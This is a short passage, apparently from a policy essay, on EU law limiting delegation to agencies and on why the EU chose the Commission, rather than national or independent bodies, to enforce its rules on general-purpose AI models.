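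Since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice has also limited how much discretion EU institutions can delegate to bodies that the treaties do not mention. In 2014 it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling in emergencies, because legislators had set conditions for such bans. An AI agency could probably order a halt on similar terms. But legislators would have to set fairly precise conditions in advance, and they may not foresee the danger.

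The EU's choice of supervisor is some evidence for these arguments. Legislators knew the data protection model and had heard several years of complaints about its delays, and they put the Commission in charge of frontier models instead. In July 2026 they gave the Commission more AI systems to supervise. They evidently valued having a single decision-maker for the whole EU, and the trouble over OpenAI's Italian fine suggests they were right.

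The EU's decision to have the Commission enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models shows that legislators preferred central enforcement to a network of national offices. It is much weaker evidence that independence is unnecessary. A central body can also be independent, as the European Data Protection Supervisor is, though it oversees only EU institutions. Legislators added the rules late in the negotiations, when using the Commission was the easiest solution, and the treaties did not require a more independent body. Their choice does not show that they had found a good reason to let politicians influence individual cases.
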